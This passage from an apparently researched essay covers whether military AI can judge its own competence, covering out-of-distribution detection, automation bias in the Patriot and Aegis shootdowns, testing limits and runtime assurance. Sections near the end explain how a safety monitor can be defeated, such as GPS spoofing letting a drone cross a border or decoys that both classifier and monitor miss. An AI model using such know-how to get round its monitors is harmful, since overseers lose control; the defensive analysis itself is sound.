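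An alarm with a 16% chance of being real can still be useful. It raises the chance of novelty from 1% to 16%, while silence lowers it to about 0.05%. If the drone responds to an alarm by taking a second photograph, false alarms do little harm, since they waste only five photographs for each real discovery. But if it responds by flying home, five in six of the missions it abandons were going normally.

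The share of novel cases also changes. In an exercise where only 1 case in 1,000 is novel, 2% of the same detector's alarms are correct. If an enemy in a war introduces enough new equipment and disguises to make 1 case in 10 novel, 68% are correct. Operators who learned from exercises to ignore the alarm would then ignore it in the war, when it is usually correct.

### Failing at the task and at the self-assessment

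The most serious objection to self-assessment is that it may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions in which the system fails at its task. Li and colleagues explain why this happens in systems that learn from examples. A neural network first reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, and then computes its answer from them. Training rewards features that separate the known types of object, so a network trained to tell cars from trucks may not learn features that distinguish a dog from either. If a dog happens to produce the same features as a truck, any score computed from those features will be the same for both.

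To demonstrate this, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, did barely better than chance. Given a picture of a dog and one from a familiar class, it would rate the dog as more unusual only about 54% of the time.

Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar images, but performance improves slowly with size. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector has. Even with features from the largest model they tested, when the classifier compared a familiar image with an unfamiliar one from a difficult set, it ranked the familiar image as less familiar in more than 5% of pairs.

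Other remedies also have faults. One is to measure the uncertainty in the model's internal settings, but this shrinks as training data accumulate, even though the dog is still unfamiliar. Another is to add an "anything else" category. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that category but had trouble with hamsters and mice. A military version would presumably catch new weapons that resembled its engineers' examples but have trouble with others.

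The researchers also trained a network to be unsure about a wide range of images from outside the categories it knew. It got better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. Training a machine to notice surprises can therefore make it worse at coping with them, which matters because the Pentagon wanted machines that could do both.

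The objection applies to planning too. Suppose the planner had simulated the fighter jet's route a thousand times before the jet was lost to longer-range missiles. The jet would have survived every run because the simulation used the same wrong missile range, and the planner would have reported near-certain success. The two indicators that Israelsen and colleagues worked out in full, on planning and on likely outcomes, both assume that the machine's model of the world is correct. The researchers would test the model itself by comparing its predictions with records of past missions, but the doughnut truck has no such records before its first delivery on a new road network.

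Theorists disagree about how general the difficulty is. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, but also found practical settings where the conditions of those proofs don't hold. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Roughly, the weaker definition lets the number of examples needed vary by problem, with no single number that is enough for all of them. This is encouraging for research, but a buyer can't use it to work out how many examples a particular drone will need.

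People can sometimes recognise a task they can't do, so the objection is too strong if it rules this out. A person who can't read Chinese can see at once that a page is in Chinese, because noticing an unknown script takes much less knowledge than reading it. The dangerous cases are those where people think they understand something and get no warning that they don't, as when an English reader sees the German word "Gift", which means "poison".

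### Separate monitors, physical checks and cautious defaults

One approach is to have separate software do the assessment. The Defense Science Board described a simulator on board a robot that would test incoming commands and check the results against rules before the robot acted. BAE Systems, a defence company, built a monitor called MindfuL for DARPA's CAML program. According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*, MindfuL describes the surroundings using topics such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny", compares them with a memory of past conditions and alerts the operator when the difference is statistically significant.

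A monitor like this can detect rain even if the classifier it watches never learned to represent rain. It may also detect a failing sensor, because corrupted data look new. But during a mission the monitor reads the same sensor data as the classifier. If a decoy produces the same data as a real launcher, the classifier will mislabel it and the monitor will not flag the error.

The probability of a failure without warning is

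P(task fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the task fails).

If the task software fails on 10% of flights and the monitor misses 10% of those failures, 1% of flights fail without warning. If the same conditions tend to cause both to fail, and the monitor misses 60% of the software's failures, 6% of flights fail without warning. A monitor can have a good average record over all flights and still miss most failures, so testers need to know how it did on the flights where the task software failed. The monitor should also differ from that software as much as possible, for instance by using other sensors or learning from a much wider range of objects.

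Physical checks go further in this direction because they don't depend on learned features. The Board recommended "reality checks" on sensor inputs and extra sensors to overcome spoofing. If a laser measurement shows that a supposed truck is 14 metres long, and no truck in the software's catalogue is longer than 12, the label is suspect however high its confidence. Such checks are hard to defeat because an enemy can't change the laws of physics. But they catch only what is impossible or inconsistent, so they would miss a launcher of ordinary size whose missiles fly further than before until it fired.

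The remaining reply is to make caution the default. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) proposes that a robot first check whether it knows its environment. If it doesn't, it asks a person about its competence there; otherwise it estimates its competence from earlier experience. The robot should have to establish that it knows a place before relying on its own estimate, but it still has to recognise when a place is unknown, and it has nobody to ask during a radio blackout.

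Some cautious rules don't need such recognition. An order can confine a drone to a certain valley, to daylight and to the next two hours, and a map and a clock are enough to enforce it when the satellite signal is reliable. The drone can still misjudge a launcher inside the valley, but these limits restrict how far and for how long it can act on the mistake. They also forbid flights that would have gone well, and a commander who sets them tightly enough to be safe gives up some of the freedom to adapt that the Pentagon wanted from autonomy.

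## Trust that matches reliability, and the danger of automation bias

The Pentagon wanted machines that could judge their own competence partly so that people would know when to rely on them. DARPA's CAML program later took up this idea. A machine's warning about its own limits helps only if someone acts on it. Operators will ignore the warning if they believe every label the drone produces, and they will ignore even correct labels if they have stopped believing any of them.

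Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a machine without checking all its work. Trustworthiness is how reliably the machine does a given job in given conditions. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness, much as a calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. An operator overtrusts a machine by relying on it where it does badly, and undertrusts it by refusing its help where it does well. The same operator can do both. They might accept the drone's guess about a new missile launcher, then recount the trucks, which it always counts correctly.

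Automation bias is a form of overtrust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. In severe cases, people trust the machine's output over plain evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

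### Six barriers to trust

In 2016 the Defense Science Board listed six barriers to trust between people and autonomous machines. A machine may sense and reason so differently from its human teammates that they interpret the same scene differently. It may be unaware of its own condition or surroundings. Its operator may be unable to see what it is doing, predict its next move, stop it in time or find out afterwards why it acted. It may have a different goal from its human teammates, as in many airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation. The crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was abandoning the landing. Clumsy interfaces slow communication when seconds matter, and a machine that learns will change after testing, so the tests it passed will no longer fully cover its behavior.

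Self-assessment would remove only part of this list. A machine could know its limits perfectly and still bury the warning in a poor display.

The Board concluded that people misapply a system when they trust it too much or too little. It expected the military to use distrusted systems only in extreme cases, such as missions that nobody could carry out any other way.

### Patriot before 2003

The Army's Patriot air defence system provides the best-documented case of misplaced trust in a military machine. Its radar detects an object, its software classifies it, and a crew in a control station decides whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system needs an operator's authorisation to fire, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

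*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the history of the Patriot missile system from the viewpoint of an Army psychologist who had worked on it since the late 1970s. The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where the software is much more likely to misidentify objects. Early studies found the logic too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use automatic mode.

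In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because people can't manage each step of intercepting a ballistic missile in the time available. Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, but the Army regarded the system as a success. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Army had meanwhile reduced its crews' training and experience. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had deteriorated.

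### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic challenge through the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which prompts friendly aircraft to reply with a code, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

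The British inquiry report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado on a normal descent met them. The report also found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

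The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of who was in the air. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado should still have responded in Mode 4, the encrypted form, but its IFF had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit.

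The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. Pilots had a procedure for flying without IFF, but the Tornado's crew couldn't use it because they didn't know their IFF had failed. The crew's ignorance of the failure is a better argument for AI that can judge its own limits than anything the Patriot software did, because a warning light for a failed transponder is about the simplest form of self-assessment. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning, and checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

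### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer had either forgotten or never known, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was the third airman to die in the two shootings.

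US Central Command's official account differs. Its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), said that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In both accounts, people believed there was a missile when there wasn't, but the accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. They also seem to conflict on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if nobody acted on the recommendation.

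According to the official summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. Matching reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each report is ten times as likely when there is a real missile as when there isn't. Three independent reports then multiply the odds of a real missile by 1,000. But if any interference that caused one false report would cause all three, the three together multiply the odds by only ten.

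### How far automation bias explains the shootings

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) calculated this as an error rate of 18%. In a separate study of Patriot, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

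Two shootings in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%. Crews who see thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely can therefore think the system is almost perfect, even though nearly one in five of the targets it fires on is friendly. The same base-rate problem makes most novelty alarms false, but a false alarm in this system can kill someone.

The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley called the crews' behaviour "automation misuse", a term from the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley. He had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he had a stake in this diagnosis. But the British inquiry and the Board also criticised the training to trust the system, so that criticism doesn't depend on his word.

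Even so, the Tornado is a weaker example of automation bias than its fame suggests. Automation bias implies that a person overlooked, or didn't look for, evidence that the machine was wrong. This crew saw a missile symbol, got no reply to their challenge, and had a minute to decide without a wider picture. Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the route the aircraft had to fly. The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls, two of which were poor IFF and poor data sharing between systems.

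Much of the misplaced trust in Patriot was the Army's. Operational tests had shown that the system's software misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information was never included in the crews' training. Without it, crews couldn't adjust their trust to account for those failures.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Distrust had replaced overtrust, and it did no damage only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

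The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions, built similar incidents into training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Board had asked for training scenarios that "contain unbriefed surprises", which in effect required operators to handle novelty too. In 2017 Hawley judged the changes incomplete. Training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and operational tests still produced errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. He thought rote drills had made the operators brittle in the same sense as the software.

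Pentagon policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but having an operator at the controls doesn't guarantee it. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles and has modes much like Patriot's, including one in which it fires unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show that an organisation's rules and training can shape how much people rely on similar technology.

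On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The crew can also automate single tasks, such as sending IFF challenges or removing weather clutter from the screen, without automating the decision to fire. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to have other aircraft inspect a contact that didn't reply. But it also told them to assume the contact was hostile if time was short, which wouldn't have saved the Tornado.

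Three years before that manual, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. The crew would have done better to trust Aegis.

The Navy's approach failed in another way on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified their jet as an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthis. The IFF system wasn't working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. It had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it,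 according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

Investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to fire. The U.S. Navy also blamed too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning the crew didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and it found the IFF problem on other ships too.

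The comparison is good evidence that two services can form different habits around similar machines. It doesn't show that the Navy's habits are safer, since the missions differ and nobody has published how many decisions the crews got right. Involving more people in the decision can't help much if none of them knows that the equipment for identifying friendly forces has failed.

### What a warning is worth

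We can calculate the value of knowing when an aid is reliable by using an imaginary one that identifies vehicles. Suppose it is right 90% of the time in familiar conditions and 40% of the time in unfamiliar ones, which make up 20% of cases. The operator alone is right 70% of the time in both.

An operator who always accepts the aid's answer is right in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% of cases. One who ignores the aid is right in 70%. If an accurate warning marks every unfamiliar case and the operator takes over only in those cases, the right answer is reached in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. Compared with this best policy, overtrust lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points and complete distrust lowers it by 16. Switching the aid off after a few bad mistakes would therefore reduce accuracy further.

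The ranking changes if an enemy raises the share of unfamiliar cases to 60%:

| What the operator does | 20% of cases unfamiliar | 60% of cases unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the aid | 80% | 60% |
| Always ignores the aid | 70% | 70% |
| Switches on an accurate warning | 86% | 78% |

The warning is now worth 18 points to an operator who would otherwise accept everything, which has become the worst policy of the three.

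Real warnings are imperfect. Return to the case where 20% of conditions are unfamiliar, and suppose the warning catches a share *d* of the unfamiliar cases but also goes off in a share *f* of the familiar ones. The overall accuracy is then

80 + 6*d* − 16*f* per cent.

False alarms lower accuracy because the operator replaces an answer that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time. With a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar cases and has a 5% false alarm rate, accuracy is 84.9%. If the detector catches only 40%, which is closer to what common methods achieved on images, accuracy is 81.6%, barely better than always accepting the aid. An operator who acts on only half the warnings gets half of either gain.

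The calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are when weapons are involved. It also assumes the operator is as accurate in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones. If darkness or camouflage also lowers the operator's accuracy to 40%, even a perfect warning adds nothing.

### Cadets and civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's, then received advice and could change their answer. The link between knowledge of AI and over-reliance on it resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident, so over-reliance didn't simply fall as knowledge rose.

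Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. In some rounds, participants received no advice. In the others, the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still undergoing testing. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right.

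The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians (baseline rates of 6.5% and 11.6%). A summary table in the same paper gives higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio. The cadets also knew more about AI and were more doubtful of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI was more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, while civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points.

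Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The result is encouraging, but the cadets were also better at the task, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. In the practice rounds, they were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so frequent switching isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The researchers control statistically for individual differences, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

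In the experiment, the confidence label made virtually no difference among the young civilians, who changed their answers 11.7% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 11.4% when it wasn't. The cadets did respond to the label, as did the full sample of 9,000. People can therefore use such information, but a designer can't assume they will.

Responding to the label didn't help anyone in this experiment, however, because well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the others. The label also described the adviser only as a whole. A machine that reported its confidence in each answer would give more useful information, and people might treat it differently.

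### When warnings fail

A confidence display can also increase overtrust. In both groups, participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested algorithm, even though that advice was as likely to be wrong as any other. An enemy's decoy could cause the same overtrust by leading a classifier to assign high confidence to a wrong label. The mistake would be more persuasive the better the display's usual record was. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

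Explanations do not reliably correct misplaced trust. The same paper cites research suggesting that they can make it more likely if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people check the answer for themselves seem to work better, but they take time, and the Tornado's attackers had very little.

People also ignore warnings. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel, according to a 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to make the alerts more prominent. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered this change.

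More alerts can also make a situation harder to understand. When Air France Flight 447 lost consistent speed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, its autopilot shut off and the crew put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. A computer voice repeatedly announced the stall, but so many other alerts were arriving that the pilots did not recognise what was happening, and the aircraft crashed.

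These cases show that designers who add a confidence figure to a screen also have to test what operators do when the figure changes. Warnings may still be useful, since accident records leave out the occasions when one worked.

### Taking over in a hurry

The Air France pilots also had to take control of an aircraft that had been flying itself, just when flying it became hard. The Defense Science Board called this a major problem throughout the history of automation. A person busy with something else can't suddenly switch attention and diagnose a complex fault that the machine has been handling.

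According to Hawley, operators who only monitor a system notice problems later and take longer to respond. Over the years, they also lose the skills they would need to take over, and the extreme situations in which those skills matter are hard to reproduce in simulators. Staying alert while nothing happens is also tiring. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of Patriot crews, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

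This weakens the case for warnings that simply hand over control. In the earlier example, the perfect warning raised accuracy from 80% to 86% because the operator was right in 70% of the unfamiliar cases. If an unprepared operator is right in only 50% of those cases, overall accuracy is 82%. At 30%, it is 78%, which is lower than the 80% achieved without the warning.

Constant manual control isn't a general solution either. Hawley accepts that heavy automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who supervised each interception too closely could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board hoped to avoid sudden handovers by having machines explain what they were doing as they worked, and by giving people and machines a better understanding of each other's goals and plans. Either measure would help only if it kept the operator informed before the emergency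 began.

Some of the most useful warnings don't require a person to take over at the last minute. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF challenge during its mission, so a working fault light might have alerted its crew long before they began their descent. The Gettysburg's IFF problems had gone on for weeks, so there was time to tell the sailors on watch.

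## Why testing before use could not settle the matter

Operational tests had revealed that Patriot's software misclassified aircraft, and the Army's mistake was to leave this out of its crews' training. Tests reveal less about software that learns from examples, which gave the Pentagon another reason to want machines that could judge their own limits.

In the traditional method, as the Defense Science Board described it in 2012, testers repeat a scripted test, measure the system's response and compare it with a written specification. The Pentagon also divides testing into two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still fix them. In operational testing, independent testers find out whether the finished system works in realistic conditions.

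A scripted test suits a missile that has to land within 5 metres of its target. It is less suitable for a drone that chooses its own route through a valley, because many routes may be acceptable. Safety staff at test ranges made the problem worse by confining each machine to an area based on its scripted path. If it strayed, they often aborted the test, and in many cases a termination system then destroyed or damaged the machine. A drone that strayed for a good reason could therefore be destroyed or damaged as if it were out of control.

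In 2012 the Board also found that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field. The Board attributed this to urgent needs in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which led the services to send prototypes before testing was finished. The finding therefore doesn't show that such testing is ineffective.

Those wars do illustrate another weakness of written specifications, which is that troops used the machines in ways nobody had specified, such as arming the Predator surveillance drone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the older example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. People did the adapting in both cases, but if the machine has to adapt, testers must find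 out whether it can.

### Counting the conditions

Suppose a drone's performance depends on 20 conditions with two values each, such as day or night, snow or no snow, and jamming or no jamming. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten flights a day, testing each combination once would take 287 years, and every further condition doubles the total. The guidebook puts the number for a real autonomous system at "billions to trillions", which 30 to 40 such conditions would produce.

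Testers don't need to try every combination, however. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, recommends combinatorial testing, among other methods. Testers choose a small set of trials that covers the interactions between conditions. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four joint settings, such as "night with snow" and "day without snow". Eight well-chosen flights can cover all 760 settings. If every failure came from a single condition or a pair, and always occurred when that condition or pair was present, those eight flights would reveal every failure.

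The method works less well when failures depend on more conditions. If a failure needs five particular settings at once, only one combination in 32 will trigger it, and eight flights will probably miss it. Engineers testing a bridge can use physics to fill the gaps between tests, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Machine-learning components may have no physical model that predicts their outputs, so testers can't safely assume that they will perform well between two tested points.

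Testers can also combine only the conditions on their list. A new kind of missile launcher isn't on it, so both the eight-flight program and the 287-year program would leave it out. This is a more serious problem than the large number of tests, because faster testing doesn't solve it.

### What 3,000 successful trials show

If a machine fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05. The answer is

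*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a machine's failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. A machine that fails once in 1,000 flights would complete 3,000 flights without a failure about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would fail about 41 times in 41,000 flights, the number the coalition flew in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Showing that a machine fails less than once in a million flights would take about three million trials without a failure.

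The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 flights took place in snow, the failure rate in snow could be nearly 10%. If none did, the trials set no limit for snow. An enemy makes the average even less useful by choosing the conditions in which the machine does worst.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 3,000 flights all covered the same ten valleys, and a drone that succeeds in a valley once always succeeds there. The testers would then have only ten independent results, and the failure rate in a new valley could be as high as 26%.

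Simulation can supply far more trials. In 2016 the Defense Science Board proposed running thousands of simulated cases, then checking the simulator against reality by testing the real machine in "corner cases", at the extremes of its performance. It reported that an Israeli aerospace company had found such simulation effective. But a limit set by three million simulated flights applies only to the simulated drone. If the simulator understates the range of enemy missiles, testers will discover the error in real flights only if they think to fly against a longer-range missile.

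### Software that changes after the test

The argument is stronger for machines that keep learning in the field. The Board wrote that such software "cannot be exhaustively tested", because its behaviour changes as it takes in data and there may be no single correct answer to compare its output with.

In an example from the department's 2025 guidebook, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but it could also keep the vehicle off a brown field that it crossed easily in its tests. The department calls test results for systems that keep learning only a "snapshot". It also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces almost everything the machine learned in training. Skills for rare but important situations are especially at risk because the machine rarely practises them.

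In the strictest view, testers must restart their count of successful trials after every change to the software. If the software changes every month and they can fit in 500 trials between changes, the upper limit they can put on the failure rate never falls below about 0.6%. This view is too strict for a small change to one part of the software, and the Board recommended building systems from modules so that engineers could replace one without retesting the whole system. But modules can depend on one another in ways their designers overlook. If a new camera module reports shadows as obstacles, an unchanged route planner may start sending the vehicle on unnecessary detours.

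Designers can avoid much of the problem of software changing after it is tested by stopping it from learning during missions. In 2025 the department wrote that learning in the field was not yet widespread, so this part of the argument applied to fewer systems than the Board's emphasis might suggest. The other two parts, that there are too many conditions to test and that the enemy can choose among them, apply even to software that never changes.

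### Lifelong testing and red teams

The Board wanted testing to begin earlier and continue for as long as the machine was in service, in a cycle of "build, test, change, modify, test, change". The strong separation between developmental and operational testing hindered this, because developers of learning software need users to try early versions and report what goes wrong. Operators would have to help shape their weapons instead of expecting them to "just work".

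The Board suggested starting with logistics software, whose results are easy to score. Testers can compare a delivery plan with the available stock and the customer's order, and an experienced planner can quickly judge its quality. Success with logistics software would be only modest evidence that the same approach works for a drone facing an enemy, where results are much harder to score.

It also wanted red teams to look for weaknesses at every stage, from the first concept to use in the field. A red team needs to understand the machine's mission and work closely with the people building it, but think independently of them. The Marines who sneaked up on DARPA's detection robot were in effect a red team. In one day, they found gaps that remained after the robot had been trained for six days on people walking around.

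A buyer needs both red teams and random trials. A red team can find a rare weakness much faster, but its results are harder to turn into a failure rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen trials produce no failure, the formula gives an upper limit on that rate, but if a red team finds nothing in 3,000 attempts, the machine may be robust or the team may not have thought of the right attacks.

Third, the Board wanted program managers to plan and budget for self-monitoring from the start. For security, it recommended that systems monitor themselves, carry redundant parts and compare their behaviour with a normal baseline, so they could alert the operator to spoofing or intrusion.

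### From the test range to the mission

The case for moving part of the work to the time of use can be set out in steps:

1. A test result applies to the software and conditions that testers tried.
2. In use, the machine will meet other conditions, and its software may have changed.
3. Nobody can know before the mission exactly which conditions it will meet, because the weather and the enemy help to decide them.
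4. Somebody or something must therefore check during the mission whether the test results still apply.
5. If no person can watch, the machine has to make the check.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. A commander could accept the risk, as the United States did when it sent prototypes to Iraq and Afghanistan. This is reasonable for a cheap camera drone over empty land, but much less so for an armed drone. A commander could also restrict the machine to conditions in which it has passed tests, but someone would have to check that those conditions held. Sometimes a thermometer or a clock is enough for this, so the fifth step doesn't always require an intelligent machine.

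Having a machine check itself during a mission can replace only part of the testing before use, because someone must first test whether it can do so. Many military systems have an operator who can notice and correct odd behaviour, and removing that person also adds work before use. According to the department's guidebook, responsibility for safety then shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

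### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance is the main engineering method for making such checks. It means monitoring a system during use and switching to a safer behaviour when the system is about to cross a limit. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to take over. A typical design has four parts:

- The untrusted controller does the job. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
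- The fallback is a simple behaviour, such as braking and hovering, that engineers have verified.
- The monitor predicts where the controller's next command would take the machine.
- The switching rule decides which of the two is in control.

*R* is the set of situations from which the fallback can still keep the machine within its limits. At each check, the monitor determines whether the machine would still be in *R* at the next check if it carried out the controller's command, even in the worst case allowed for. If so, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback takes over at once, while it can still work. A machine that starts in *R* therefore never crosses its limits, however bad the controller's commands are.

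Suppose a drone must not cross a border. Its top speed *v* is 40 metres per second, and the fallback brakes at a rate *a* of 4 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every *t* = 0.5 seconds, and the drone's position may be wrong by up to *e* = 30 metres. The controller may keep control as long as the measured distance to the border is at least

*v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* + *e* = 200 + 20 + 30 = 250 metres.

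At any shorter distance, the drone brakes. Engineers can prove that this works without knowing anything about the neural network. The F-16 system that takes control when the plane is about to hit the ground works similarly.

But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If an enemy spoofs the GPS signal so that the drone seems 150 metres further from the border than it is, the monitor won't trigger braking until the drone is actually 100 metres away or less. The drone needs 200 metres to stop, so it will cross the border. Its inertial system may not detect a shift that small.

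Runtime assurance also needs a limit defined by things the machine can measure, such as "Stay 250 metres from the border." "Don't mistake a missile launcher for a truck" doesn't qualify, because a monitor would have to recognise launchers itself to detect the classifier's mistakes. A designer can still limit the harm from a wrong label, without correcting it, by keeping the drone a kilometre from every vehicle or by forbidding it to fire without approval.

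### The onboard simulator and the second Aegis processor

The Defense Science Board's onboard simulator is a variation on this design. It would try out a robot's commands before the robot acted on them, to guard against malicious commands as well as mistaken ones. If it predicted that the robot was about to be compromised, it could also erase important data and programs before anyone could study them.

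A simulator can check a longer series of actions than the border rule can, such as whether a robot that enters a building will be able to get out again. But it needs a model of the building, and if that model leaves out a locked door, the simulator will show the robot getting out when it would actually be trapped. Adding detail to the simulator lets it check more, but also creates more opportunities for error.

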